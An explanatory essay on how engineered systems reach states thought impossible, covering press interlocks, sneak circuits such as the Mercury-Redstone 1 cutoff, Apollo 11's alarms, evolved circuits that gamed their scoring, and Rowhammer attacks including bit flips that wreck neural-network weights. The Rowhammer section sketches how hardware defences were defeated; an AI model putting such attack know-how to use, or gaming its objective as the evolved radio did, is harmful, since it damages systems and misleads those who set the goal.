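# Unanticipated interactions in engineered systems and the return of failures thought impossible

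## What it means to call a failure impossible

An unanticipated interaction is an effect of one part of an engineered system on another that the designers did not account for. Some of these interactions cause a condition that somebody had deliberately ruled out. Engineers rule out dangerous conditions in several ways: they wire a circuit so that current cannot reach a motor, write a check into a program, set a procedure, calculate that the odds are too small to matter or, with machine-learning systems, train a behaviour away. Accident investigators and computer-security researchers have still found systems in the excluded condition, sometimes with every part in working order. The study of how this happens is mainly part of system safety and reliability engineering, and researchers now ask similar questions about AI systems.

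Much depends on the word "impossible", which engineers use for at least five different claims. A simple machine is enough to tell them apart.

### A press with four states

A mechanical power press shapes metal by driving a heavy slide down onto a die. A movable guard keeps the operator's hands out of the gap, and the press may close only when the guard is shut. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's legally binding standard *Mechanical power presses* requires an interlock between such a guard and the clutch, which connects the motor to the slide.

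The *state* of a system is a complete description of it at one moment: every switch position, stored value and physical condition that matters. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues include computation, communication, stored information, interconnection and physical condition in the state, and describe a system's behaviour as a sequence of states. For the press, we can start with just whether the guard is shut and whether the slide is coming down.

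| | Slide at rest | Slide coming down |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard shut** | ready | normal stroke |
| **Guard open** | loading | forbidden |

A designer can make the fourth combination unreachable but cannot delete it from the table. A *reachable state* is one that some sequence of inputs, faults or changes can bring about from the starting state. The press can reach the fourth combination in a single step if the slide starts while the guard is open or if the guard opens while the slide is moving. OSHA has a separate requirement for each case. The clutch must not engage unless the guard is in position, and the guard must not open until the die has closed or the slide has stopped. An interlock that meets only the first requirement still allows the guard to open while the slide is moving.

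Even then, the table makes the machine look safer than it is. The controller receives no information about the guard itself, only about a switch that the guard presses when it shuts. Adding the switch reading as a third yes-or-no variable turns the four states into eight. Two of these are dangerous because the slide is coming down with the guard open, one for each reading of the switch. A program with the rule "no stroke unless the switch reads shut" excludes the two states in which the slide comes down while the switch reads open, but only one of those is dangerous. The program does not prevent the other dangerous state, in which the slide comes down with the guard open and the switch reading shut. The press avoids that state only as long as the switch reading matches the position of the guard.

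The sensor must be right, and several other conditions must also hold. The wiring must contain no other path to the clutch, because a frayed wire that touches the metal frame can complete a circuit that isn't on any drawing. OSHA requires protection against an accidental ground that would operate the press. The program in the controller must be the one the engineers tested, and it no longer is if somebody edits it or swaps the control unit. OSHA makes anyone who modifies a press responsible for meeting its construction rules. Nothing else may drive the slide. The slide is heavy, so its counterbalance must be able to hold it in mid-stroke without the brake. After a power cut, the motor must stay off until someone presses the start button.

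The standard sets a weaker requirement for cases where the parts themselves may break. When the guard is out of position, the clutch "cannot be activated", but when relays or limit switches fail, the circuits need only "minimize the possibility of an unintended stroke".

### Faults, latent conditions and suppressed behaviour

Suppose the contacts of the guard switch have welded together, so that it always indicates a shut guard. Avižienis and colleagues would call the weld a *fault*, the judged or supposed cause of an error. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *failure* is the event in which the service delivered departs from correct service. While the guard is shut, the reading is correct and the fault is dormant. When the operator lifts the guard, the reading becomes wrong, which is an error, though the press is still at rest. If someone then trips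 the press, the slide comes down with the guard open, which is a failure. Months may pass between the weld and the failure, and many errors never lead to one.

The weld is also a *latent condition*, a flaw or leftover that has no effect until some other event occurs. A latent condition can exist even when every component is sound, as when an electrician bridges the switch with a wire during a repair and forgets to remove it. OSHA's rules on "control reliability", which apply to some presses, limit how long a failure in the controls can stay hidden. After such a failure, the press must still be able to stop, but it must not start another stroke until someone has corrected the failure. The failure must also show up in a simple test or on an indicator.

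A *suppressed behaviour* is something a system could do that its makers have blocked, switched off or trained away without removing what produces it. Closing while the guard is open is a suppressed behaviour of every interlocked press, because the motor, clutch and slide can still do it and only the interlock prevents it. Many presses can also run continuously, and an employer who locks the selector at single stroke suppresses this but leaves the circuits for it in the cabinet.

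The phrase "trained away" applies to language models, programs that compute how likely each possible continuation of a text is. In *pretraining*, developers adjust a model's many internal numbers, or weights, until it predicts the text of a huge collection well. Then, in *fine-tuning*, they train it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as examples of good answers and refusals. If a fine-tuned model no longer gives some dangerous answer, it may have lost the ability to do so, or the training may only have suppressed that ability, as the locked selector suppresses continuous running.

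### Five claims behind one word

OSHA requires no guard or other safety device on a press where the opening at the die is a quarter of an inch or less, because a hand does not fit through a slot that narrow. This protection does not depend on a switch, a program or a careful operator, so it comes close to what engineers mean by a state *excluded by physical law*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in its guidance on the design of nuclear power plants, requires designers who make this claim to show that the sequence of events cannot occur "by the laws of nature", without relying on active components or on anything an operator does. The agency accepts that in practice this works only in very specific cases. An interlocked press would not qualify, since its clutch and controls are active components. To refute such a claim, it is usually enough to show that physical law does not rule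 out the failure in the machine as it now stands, for instance because a new die has left a gap of half an inch.

Other states are *excluded by a proof under stated assumptions*. Someone models the machine, lists the model's assumptions, and shows that no sequence of steps in the model ends in the forbidden state. OSHA's formula for presence-sensing devices, which stop a press's slide when a hand enters a sensing field, is a small proof of this kind. The field must be farther from the die than 63 inches per second multiplied by the press's stopping time, so a press that stops in a quarter of a second needs more than 15.75 inches. If the hand moves no faster than 63 inches per second and the press stops in the assumed time, the slide will stop before the hand arrives. The guarantee no longer holds if the hand moves faster or a worn brake takes longer to stop the slide, because an assumption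 is then false, even though the algebra is still correct. On some presses, OSHA requires a monitor that checks the brake at every stroke.

A system can also fail after its builders have verified it, even if their proofs are sound. *On Emergent Misbehavior*, a talk by Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, gives two ways this can happen. The builders may have proved that the system has properties P, Q and R, but the accident happens because it lacks a property S that nobody thought to require. Or they may have proved things about the components only in pairs. If A‖B ⊢ P means "A and B, running together, guarantee P", then A‖B ⊢ P and A‖C ⊢ Q do not imply A‖B‖C ⊢ P, because C may disturb the interaction between A and B. On the press, let A be the controller, B the guard switch, and C an air jet that blows finished parts off the die. The controller and switch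 guarantee that the slide stays up while the guard is open, and the controller and jet guarantee a clear die. With all three installed, the jet may shake the switch closed while the guard is open, and the slide could then come down. Rushby says this kind of gap is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

An engineer who calls a state impossible often means only that no intended path leads to it. For example, nothing on the drawings connects the start button to the clutch while the guard is open. But the drawings show only intended paths, and a single path that nobody drew, such as one through a frayed wire or a program that writes into another program's memory, makes the state possible. Rushby thinks that strict partitioning can close such paths inside a computer. Paths through the physical plant remain, and his example is Concorde's tyres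 and fuel tanks.

Other states have been *calculated as negligible*. The IAEA accepts this argument too. It prefers designers to show that a sequence of events is physically impossible, but if they cannot, they may show with a high level of confidence that it is extremely unlikely. The agency calls a sequence ruled out either way "practically eliminated", so the term can rest on a law of nature or on an estimate. It adds that meeting a numerical target does not by itself excuse designers from further engineering analysis or reasonable extra precautions. Safety goals for new plants typically limit reactor core damage to less than one event in 100,000 reactor-years. One accident does not strictly refute such a figure, which allows for rare accidents, but it is strong evidence against it when the fleet is small and young. Repeated accidents do refute it, as does the discovery that the calculation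 left out a sequence or treated connected events as independent.

The weakest claim is that a state was *never seen in testing*. If this is taken as a prediction that the state will never occur, a single occurrence refutes it. The strength of the evidence from a clean record depends on what the tests exercised. A million strokes with the guard shut reveal nothing about a welded guard switch, because the weld shows only when the guard opens. Testers also can't try every state, because each further yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states. Thirty relays and switches have 1,073,741,824 of them, and a rig that tried one per second would need 34 years. Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that thorough testing could once clear a design of its errors before use, but that this is no longer possible for modern high-technology systems.

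In a real machine, the claims depend on one another. The designer of the press may have a valid proof that the slide never comes down behind an open guard. The proof assumes that the switch works, which is supported by a calculated failure rate; that the wiring has no other path, which is supported by a drawing; and that the program is correct, which may be supported only by tests. The conclusion is no more certain than the weakest of these assumptions, however rigorous the proof.

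### When no component has failed

A welded switch is a component failure, and the remedy is a better switch or a second one. Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, separates such accidents from *component interaction accidents*, in which every part may do exactly what its requirements specify. Her example is the loss of Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft. Its landing legs generated spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal for the mechanism. The software engineers had information that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the program shut down the descent engines early and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software both worked as specified, so making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

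The boundary between a component failure and a harmful interaction is less firm than it looks in the lander example. Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system meets a specification that describes its function badly, and by that definition one could say that the lander's software failed. Peter Ladkin, who has classified computer-related factors in aviation accidents, points out that the label depends on how the analyst divides the system into subsystems. If the legs and the software are treated as one component, the landing system, then the interaction between two sound components becomes the failure of a single component. The distinction is still worth keeping because it helps engineers look for the right remedy. A failed part calls for a stronger part or a spare, while a harmful interaction calls for a change in the design or the requirements.

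Interactions also differ in whether anyone could have found them beforehand. Engineers have *overlooked* an interaction if they could have found it with the knowledge and methods of the day. An interaction *could not have been foreseen* if finding it took knowledge that nobody yet had. The lander is an overlooked case, because the noise was expected and the rule for shutting down the engines was in the requirements, but the designers did not connect the two. High-pressure steam boilers in the first half of the nineteenth century are closer to unforeseeable. Leveson recounts that engineers quickly learned a good deal about thermodynamics and the action of steam in the cylinder, but understood little about how pressure built up in the boiler or how corrosion affected it, so the safety devices they added did not work. Even so, everyone knew after the first explosions that boilers could burst,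 though nobody could explain the mechanism.

Rushby traces all such misbehaviour to ignorance of the requirements, of what each component can do or of how the components interact, and he treats "unanticipated interactions" and "overlooked assumptions" as the same thing.的Attributing every case to ignorance is probably too generous to the engineers in some cases and too harsh in others, since some gaps would have taken an afternoon's review to close and others decades of research. The sociologist Charles Perrow held that certain systems will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reject the claim that nobody can prevent them. They accept that engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario in a complex system, but argue that a thorough hazard analysis can prevent whole classes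 of accident, and that engineers can often limit the harm without a complete list of causes. Ships, for example, carry lifeboats even though no shipbuilder can name every way a ship might sink.

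## Unintended paths in circuits that work as designed

The Mars Polar Lander crashed because of an interaction between its legs and its software, both of which were sound. Electrical engineers call the same kind of problem in wiring a *sneak circuit*, an unintended path that triggers an unwanted function or blocks a wanted one although no component has failed. Boeing's *Sneak Circuit Analysis Handbook* (1970), which grew out of work on the Apollo spacecraft, divides every sneak circuit into a stimulus, a path and a response. The stimulus might be a hand on a switch or a relay changing over, and the response might be a motor that starts or a lamp that lights. The handbook's definition also covers what operators see and do, because a false abort light can lead someone to abort. The original example, from NASA, was a rocket engine that stopped just after lift-off.

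### Mercury-Redstone 1

On 21 November 1960, NASA tried to launch Mercury-Redstone 1, an uncrewed test of the rocket and capsule that would carry the first American astronauts. According to NASA's *MR-1*, a chapter in its history of Project Mercury, the engine lit on schedule and then stopped. The rocket rose four or five inches at most and settled back on its fins. The escape tower, a small rocket above the capsule for pulling an astronaut clear of a failing booster, shot up to 4,000 feet without the capsule. Three seconds later the capsule released its drogue parachute, then its main and reserve parachutes. The parachutes hung beside the fuelled rocket, and its destruct system stayed armed until the battery ran down the next morning.

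Two plugs at the base of a tail fin had connected the rocket to the ground equipment. The spaceflight-history site Drew Ex Machina describes a 60-pin control plug and a four-pin power plug, and Spaceflight Histories adds that the power cable also carried the rocket's ground connection, the return route for its current. The control plug normally came out first. This time the launch crew had substituted a longer control cable from the military version of the Redstone and clamped it, but the clamp did not take up enough slack, so the power plug came out 29 milliseconds before the control plug. In that interval the rocket still received current through the control cable but had lost its normal route to ground. About three amps flowed through the relay for a normal engine cutoff, which closed and stopped the engine.

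Two days after the launch, NASA's engineers at Cape Canaveral had a different explanation. They thought the two prongs of a tail plug always separated one after the other, and that this time the gap was longer than usual, 21 milliseconds, because the Mercury version of the rocket was heavier and rose more slowly. Their colleagues in Huntsville had not yet confirmed this, so the account with the wrong cable is probably better. In both accounts, the ground connection separated too early, which gave a relay time to close.

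Time's news story on the launch, *Lead-Footed Mercury*, reported NASA's statement that the plugs had separated this way for the first time in 60 Redstone firings. Checks on the pad could not have exposed the fault, because the relay operated incorrectly only when the booster had no ground connection, and the booster was always grounded during checkout.

The tower and parachutes behaved as they did because the capsule received the signal for a normal cutoff. In a normal flight, that signal comes after about 140 seconds of thrust, when the capsule no longer needs its escape tower and jettisons it. The same signal armed the recovery system. Pressure switches were set to release the drogue parachute at 12,800 metres and the main parachute at 3,000 metres, and the capsule on the pad was below both. The rockets for separating the capsule and slowing it down did not fire because acceleration-sensitive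 switches still blocked them. NASA reported at the time that the capsule's sequence was "a normal one for the type of signal it received".

NASA then added a ground cable long enough to stay connected until every plug was out. It also changed the booster's circuits so that a cutoff signal could reach the capsule only after 130 seconds of thrust. According to NASA, the repeat flight on 19 December succeeded.

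The circuit fits the definition of a sneak circuit, although the accident also took a mistake in assembly. Somebody had fitted the wrong cable, but it carried every signal it was supposed to carry and changed only the order in which the plugs came out. The path through the cutoff relay was already a latent condition of the design.

### The current that ran backwards

Boeing's simplified drawing of the circuit is shaped like a capital H, with power at the top of both uprights and ground at the bottom. On the left upright, current from the launch command enters through a supply plug, passes through the coil of the engine-start relay to a junction called N1, and leaves through a ground plug. On the right upright, an abort switch connects a second junction, N2, to either power or ground. The coil of the engine-cutoff relay forms the crossbar between N1 and N2.

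If the launch team turns the switch to "abort", current runs from N2 across the crossbar to N1 and out through the ground plug. The cutoff relay closes and the engine stops, as the designers intended. In a normal launch, the switch connects N2 to ground. N1 is also connected to ground, so no current flows across the crossbar.

If the ground plug comes out while the supply plug is still in, current still reaches N1, but the path down from N1 is broken. The only remaining route runs across the crossbar to N2 and from there to ground through the abort switch. A simple relay coil works whichever way the current flows, so the cutoff relay closes and the engine stops. The designers had added the ground connection at the abort switch to keep stray voltages from causing an accidental abort, but in this case it completed the path that caused one.

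### How analysts look for sneak circuits

NASA set up a search for sneak circuits in the Apollo spacecraft in early 1968. The analysts at Boeing began without an accurate definition of a sneak circuit and developed their methods by studying cases and noting what the circuits had in common.

A single circuit may run across many pages of drawings, and summary diagrams tend to leave out the wires that matter, so the analysts start with detailed schematics and the lists technicians use to build the cables. From these they draw a *network tree*, a one-page sketch with power at the top and ground at the bottom. They keep the power sources, junctions, switches, diodes, loads and grounds and drop almost everything else. They draw any plug that separates in normal operation, such as a rocket's tail plug, as a switch. At first they draw every switch as closed in all its positions at once, so that every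 conceivable path appears, and later they remove the paths that would need a switch to be in two positions at the same time.

Next they match each junction to one of five standard shapes listed in NASA's *Sneak Circuit Analysis Guideline for Electro-Mechanical Systems* (1995). The table gives a typical problem to look for in each shape.

| Shape | Layout | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | One source, one load and one ground, with no junction | A switch is open when the load is needed, or closed when it is not |
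| Power dome | Several power sources meet at a junction | Two sources of different voltage feed into each other |
| Ground dome | Several routes to ground leave a junction | The grounds differ in voltage, so a load gets too little |
| Combination dome | Several sources and several grounds share a junction | Either of the problems above |
| H pattern | A crossbar joins two lines from power to ground | Current reverses in the crossbar |

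Each shape has a checklist of questions called *clues*. The European space standard *Sneak analysis* (ECSS, 1997) gives examples such as whether current can be diverted from its target, or whether a path can exist briefly while a switch changes over. The list for the H pattern has more than 60 clues, and NASA attributes almost half of all critical sneak circuits to that shape. Analysts must also compare trees, because a relay's coil may be in one tree and the contacts it moves in another. If a clue reveals a suspicious path, they check it against the latest drawings and the equipment as built, then report it with a proposed remedy.

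Miller (1989), in *Sneak Circuit Analysis for the Common Man*, describes a circuit that opens an aircraft's cargo door. The normal door switch gets its power through a contact that closes when the landing gear is down, so it should do nothing in flight. An emergency switch can open the door with the gear up. If both switches are closed in flight, current from the emergency switch runs backwards through the normal one and lowers the landing gear. The circuit's H-shaped pattern is hard to see in the original schematic but plain in the network tree. A diode in series with the normal switch prevents the backward current by letting current through in only one direction.

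The cargo door has a *sneak path*, a route for current that nobody expected. The US Naval Sea Systems Command's *Contracting and Management Guide for Sneak Circuit Analysis (SCA)* (1980) describes another in a car. When the ignition is off but the radio and hazard lights are switched on, pressing the brake makes the radio turn on and off in time with the flashing brake lights.

Analysts usually distinguish three other kinds, and Boeing has an example of each:

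- In *sneak timing*, something happens at the wrong moment or in the wrong order. Two independent controls send "on" and "off" to a motor-driven switch at the same time, and it cycles without stopping.
- A *sneak indication* is a false or ambiguous display. One lamp lights when either of two valves is closed, so an operator who sees it cannot tell whether both are.
- A *sneak label* leads someone to operate the wrong control. Two circuit breakers carry the names of particular loads, although each can power the whole circuit. A technician who opens one of them may wrongly believe that its load is dead.

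These kinds can overlap. Boeing attributes the rocket's shutdown to a combination of an unintended path and bad timing.

### What methods based on failures can miss

Safety engineers more often use two other methods. In a *failure modes and effects analysis*, they list the ways each part of a system can fail and work out what each failure would do. In a *fault tree*, they start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it.

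It is not obvious how the first method would catch the car radio problem, because every switch, lamp and wire in that car works. It could have done better with the rocket, since an analyst who entered "ground connection lost" and carefully traced the current might have found the cutoff path. But that entry would have described a broken connection, when in fact both plugs separated as they were supposed to, but in the wrong order.

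Fault trees are more flexible, since they can include operator mistakes and ordinary events as well as broken parts. Starting from "engine stops at lift-off", an engineer would soon ask what could send current through the cutoff relay, but would include the route from N1 only if they had already noticed it. In sneak circuit analysis, analysts instead trace all the paths on the drawings first and then ask which were intended. The Navy manual suggests combining the methods, because network trees can help engineers see how a fault would spread.

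Sneak circuit analysis, by contrast, misses component failures because it assumes that every component works. An analyst could clear the wiring of a power press without considering that the contacts of its guard switch might weld together. Naval Sea Systems Command therefore warns managers against using it to replace the other analyses. It also warns that testing cannot replace sneak circuit analysis, because repeating tests does not reveal the effects of input combinations that the tests leave out. Connecting the test equipment can even create a sneak circuit.

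### From wiring to programs

ECSS defines a sneak circuit as an unexpected path for "mass, energy, data or logical sequence", so the term covers hydraulic pipes and computer programs as well as wires. In a program, the path is the order in which the computer carries out the instructions. Analysts found that flow diagrams with known sneak paths tended to share certain shapes, as circuits did, and they adapted their search programs and clues to look for these shapes. According to the Navy, the method can find infinite loops, unreachable code, and unused entrances to subroutines.

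Programmers have other ways of finding such defects. The Navy manual stated in 1980 that modern coding practice, better compilers and independent checking had reduced the need for sneak analysis of software. ECSS advises against it for software with no hardware interface if the project already requires inspections, static analysis of the code and dynamic analysis of its behaviour when run. The case for sneak analysis is stronger where a program controls equipment directly, because an unwanted path may run partly through the code and partly through the wiring.

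### Cost, secrecy and stray effects

By July 1970, the Apollo analysis had found more than 60 sneak circuits, unintended paths that careful engineers had left in a crewed spacecraft. Crews could avoid most of them by changing a procedure, so few seem to have needed new wiring. The count comes from Boeing, which was doing the work under contract, and it does not show how many would ever have caused trouble.

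Finding these paths was expensive. The Navy manual put the cost, in 1979 dollars, at $29 for each resistor, $79 for each relay or switch and $468 for each large integrated circuit, which came to $103,800 for a sample system of 1,000 parts. Analyzing software cost about $10 per instruction. These figures came from contracts without competitive bidding, so they may overstate the necessary cost. Still, in 1995 NASA recommended the analysis only where the potential for a hazard was high.

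A full analysis also needs production-level drawings, and by the time those exist, changing the design is expensive. Miller adds that the contractors who could do the work kept their software and many of their clue lists secret, and that the technique had become known as a "black art". He tried to make it accessible to ordinary designers with simple rules, such as giving each load one power source and one ground return, and keeping switches off the ground side. A designer who follows these rules is less likely to create an H.

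The US Air Force laboratory that sponsored Miller's work also released a free program for personal computers. The program searches directly for any branch that can carry current both ways, rather than looking for the standard shapes, according to Rome Air Development Center's *Automated Sneak Circuit Analysis Technique* (1990). Given a simplified version of the Redstone circuit, it found the path through the cutoff relay. The user still had to decide whether each path was possible in practice and whether it mattered.

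Gregory (2017), in *Sneak Path Analysis*, writes that safety engineers have not adopted the method globally. He regrets this because he thinks no other technique can replace some of its features. He proposes adding a revised version to the hazard and operability study, a review that many industries already use, and reports that it gave repeatable results on practical examples. Changes in electronics may partly explain why the method is not more common. ECSS considers it best suited to circuits with separate components and relatively few chips, and expects little from tracing paths in a system that the analyst can only draw as a couple of black-box microprocessors.

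Even with unlimited time and money, an analyst could not be sure of finding every sneak circuit in a system, because, according to the Navy manual, there is virtually no way to check whether an analysis has found them all. The search also covers only connections that appear on the drawings, so it would normally miss stray capacitance, an effect in which two conductors that lie close together can pass a signal between them although no wire joins them. In a transistor amplifier, stray capacitance can feed the output back to the input and make the circuit oscillate.

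## Physical side effects that act as connections

Stray capacitance is one form of *parasitic coupling*, in which one part affects another through a physical side effect that the design does not account for. The side effect may be an electric field, heat, vibration or a dip in a shared power supply. The air jet that might shake the power press's guard switch closed is another example, because the drawings show no connection between the jet and the switch.

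Unlike a sneak circuit, a parasitic coupling follows a path that is not on the drawings. Engineers usually know such side effects exist but assume each one is too small to matter and treat it as zero. Testing that assumption requires measuring the real equipment under conditions in which the effect is large.

### Two power supplies out of step

As Apollo 11's lunar module descended to the Moon on 20 July 1969, its guidance computer raised five alarms in less than five minutes. The alarm codes, 1201 and 1202, meant that the computer had more work than it could finish.

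The extra work came from the rendezvous radar, which the astronauts needed to find the command module after leaving the surface. Sensors on the radar's antenna measured two angles, and converters turned the sensors' signals into pulses for the computer to count. The sensors ran on an 800-hertz supply from one piece of equipment, while the converters compared the signals with an 800-hertz reference from another. In *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer*, Eyles (2004), one of the lander's programmers, traces the trouble to the specification for this interface. It required the two supplies to have the same frequency but did not require them to be in phase, so their peaks could come at different moments. The phase difference was random because it depended on when the computer began sending a synchronizing signal. On Apollo 11 it was close to the worst possible value. The converters received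 signals that matched no real angle, and they counted up or down at nearly their top speed of 6,400 pulses a second for each angle.

Each pulse occupied the computer for one memory cycle of 11.72 microseconds. MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969), a letter by the software project's director, George Cherry, written two weeks after the landing, calculates the total as 2 × 6,400 × 0.00001172 = 0.15, or 15% of the computer's time. The lander's manufacturer, Grumman, later found in tests that the converters slowed down briefly even in the worst case, and put the maximum loss at 13.36%.

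The computer started its main navigation and guidance job every two seconds, whether or not the previous run had finished. With less time, some runs did not finish, and each unfinished copy kept its own block of working memory. The computer had eight basic blocks and five larger ones for vector calculations. When it ran out of either kind, the program raised an alarm, cleared the queue and restarted only the essential jobs. In his recollection *Apollo 11 Program Alarms*, Adler (1998), another of the programmers, attributes the alarms to repeated jobs that processed rendezvous radar data. But Cherry's list of the jobs that could run during the landing contains no such job, so leftover copies of the guidance job are the more likely cause.

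The wires between Apollo 11's radar and computer were on the drawings, so this is not purely a case of parasitic coupling. The designers had left out the effect of a phase difference on the computer time available for landing. The interaction could also have been foreseen. Cherry wrote that some people knew how the radar interface worked and a great many knew what a 15% loss of time would do to the landing, but "these folks never got together on the subject". According to Eyles, engineers had even noticed and documented the phase problem while testing an earlier lander, but nobody corrected it.

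The laboratory's simulator for checking the landing program did not reproduce the stray pulses. Cherry thought that the tests would have exposed the overload if it had. The crew's checklist put the radar switch in a position that let the pulses through, but as far as the programmers knew, that position was harmless. For later flights, they changed the program to stop the converters whenever the switch was in any such position.

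### Circuits found by trial and error

On Apollo 11, the phase difference arose by chance. Parasitic couplings appear more reliably when a computer searches for a design by testing many variations on real hardware and keeping those that score best. The search does not follow engineering drawings, so any physical effect that raises the score can become part of the design.

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes an experiment on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells can be reconnected by loading new settings. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, but Thompson provided no clock or other timing component. Each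 cell responded within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times shorter than the periods of the tones.

A genetic algorithm began with 50 random settings. It loaded each onto the chip, played ten half-second tones and scored the setting by the difference between the average output voltages for the two frequencies. It then bred the next 50 by recombining the better settings and changing a few bits at random. After two or three weeks and about 4,100 generations, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

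To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson traced every path that led to the output, much as a sneak circuit analyst would. About half of the cells and wires had no such path. He then found which cells he could hold at a constant value without harming the result, which left 32 that mattered. Some of these had no connected path to the output, so deleting every part without one would have broken the circuit. Holding one of them constant badly disrupted the circuit, although no other cell received the value it computed. Two working connections also passed through that cell, so the disturbance may have travelled only a very short distance. Thompson suggested that the cells influenced their neighbours through the power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

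The circuit also depended on conditions that designers normally try to make irrelevant. It worked over the range of about 10°C it was exposed to during the search, but made errors at 43.0°C and 23.5°C. When Thompson loaded the best settings onto another corner of the same chip, their score fell by about 7%. Another 100 generations restored perfect performance there.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's search for a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. He gave the search ten transistors and a board of programmable switches, but none of the capacitors that normally set the timing. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so he also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a later account of the experiment, describes this reward as an easy first target, after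 which the search could refine the noise into a stable wave.

Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, with the copper tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial. The signals were steady enough over the two milliseconds of each measurement to score well.

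Thompson's search used a neglected effect to do the job he had set. Layzell's scoring could not distinguish a circuit that generated a signal from one that received it, so his search used a neglected effect to score well without doing the job. Modeling the known side effects would not necessarily have revealed the problem in advance. When Layzell simulated the successful oscillators with all the stray capacitance he expected in the physical circuit, the simulated versions did not oscillate.

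*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2018 collection, contains many more stories of searches that surprised the people running them. Its organizers asked researchers for anecdotes, so the collection shows that such results happen but not how often.

### Rowhammer

A computer's working memory, or DRAM, stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks away, so the memory controller refreshes the cells every 32 to 64 milliseconds in ordinary computers. The cells are arranged in rows, and the chip has to activate a whole row to read any part of it. Each activation also makes cells in nearby rows leak slightly faster. Normally a refresh restores the charge long before this matters, but if a program activates the same row often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, an effect called *Rowhammer*. The program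 can cause this without writing to the neighbouring row, or even having permission to write to it.

The number of activations needed has fallen as manufacturers have changed their memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) collected earlier measurements and added their own for GDDR6, the memory on many graphics cards. DDR3 and DDR4 are successive generations of ordinary computer memory, LPDDR4 is a low-power version, and HBM2 is used in large graphics processors.

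| Memory | Fewest activations that flipped a bit |
|---|---|
| DDR3 | 139,000 |
| HBM2 | about 20,000 |
| GDDR6 | about 12,300 |
| DDR4 | 10,000 |
| LPDDR4 | 4,800 |

In 2014, researchers described Rowhammer, an effect in which repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighboring rows. A year later, according to *Thunderhammer* (2025), Seaborn and Dullien used it to gain control of a computer's operating system. The system's memory protection blocked forbidden writes, on the assumption that a program could change a memory location only by writing to it.

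Refreshing memory more often gives an attacker less time, but it prevents bit flips only if the number of activations that fit between two refreshes stays below the threshold. The measured threshold fell by more than 90% from DDR3 to DDR4, so a refresh interval that was safe for DDR3 might not be safe for DDR4.

Manufacturers of DDR4 added a countermeasure called *target row refresh*. A small circuit tracks the rows that a program activates most often and refreshes their neighbours early. The circuit can track only a limited number of rows, and the TRRespass attack by Frigo and colleagues spread its activations over more rows than that, so some went untracked. The defence had depended on only a few rows being busy at once. It also depended on a representative sample of activations, because the circuit checks them only at certain moments. Another attack, Blacksmith, exploited those gaps between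 checks.

*Error-correcting code* (ECC) memory tolerates flips instead of trying to prevent them. It stores extra bits with each block of data, usually enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. This design assumes flips are so rare that three never occur in the same block between checks, which is reasonable for isolated faults. But an attacker can aim several flips at one block, and Lin and colleagues note that more than two can cause the code to "correct" the data to a wrong value. An attack called ECCploit defeated ECC on ordinary computers.

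DDR5, the next generation of memory, at first seemed much safer. *TFL* (2026) recounts that the first successful attack on it, ZenHammer, worked on only one of ten modules. Later analyses attributed this to more frequent refreshes, undocumented defences and the behaviour of the memory controller, which kept attackers from activating any row often enough to flip bits. The cells themselves were no more resistant, and a later attack, Phoenix, got past these defences and flipped bits reliably. The protection had depended on the difficulty of accumulating enough activations, which attackers could overcome with better technique.

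### One flipped bit in a neural network

Graphics processors also had some accidental protection. Their memory takes up to four times as long to respond to a request as an ordinary processor's, and the memory that Lin and colleagues studied was refreshed every 22 milliseconds. A program that made one request after another could not activate rows often enough between refreshes. But graphics processors can run thousands of operations in parallel, so the researchers raised the rate about fivefold by making many requests at once instead of waiting for each to finish.

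They flipped eight bits in four sections of the memory on an Nvidia A6000, a graphics card for workstations. They got so few flips partly because this card also had a tracking circuit, which could apparently track 16 rows. To overwhelm it, they had to divide the activations among so many rows that each received only about 16,000 per refresh interval, not far above the threshold. They found no flips on two other Nvidia models.

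In a neural network, the effect of changing eight bits out of 48 gigabytes depends on which bits of which numbers change, whereas eight random errors in a picture that size would rarely matter. The researchers tested five networks that classify photographs, whose weights were stored as 16-bit numbers. Each weight has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent, which sets its scale, and ten for the digits. Changing the highest bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 normally multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. The distorted value then spreads through the later calculations.

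Two of the four flips landed on that bit. The accuracy of ResNet50, one of the networks, fell from 80.26% to less than 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among the 1,000 categories. The other two flips landed among the digits and changed the accuracy of every network by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The large drops are the worst results of 50 attempts. For each attempt, the researchers moved the network to a different place in memory so that the flip hit another weight. Attackers would need fewer attempts. With one of the two damaging flips, eight were enough for an average loss of more than 99% of the networks' accuracy. The attack requires the attacker and the victim to share a graphics card and to have data in the same section of memory. When the researchers tried networks with 32-bit weights, none of their flips reached the critical bit.

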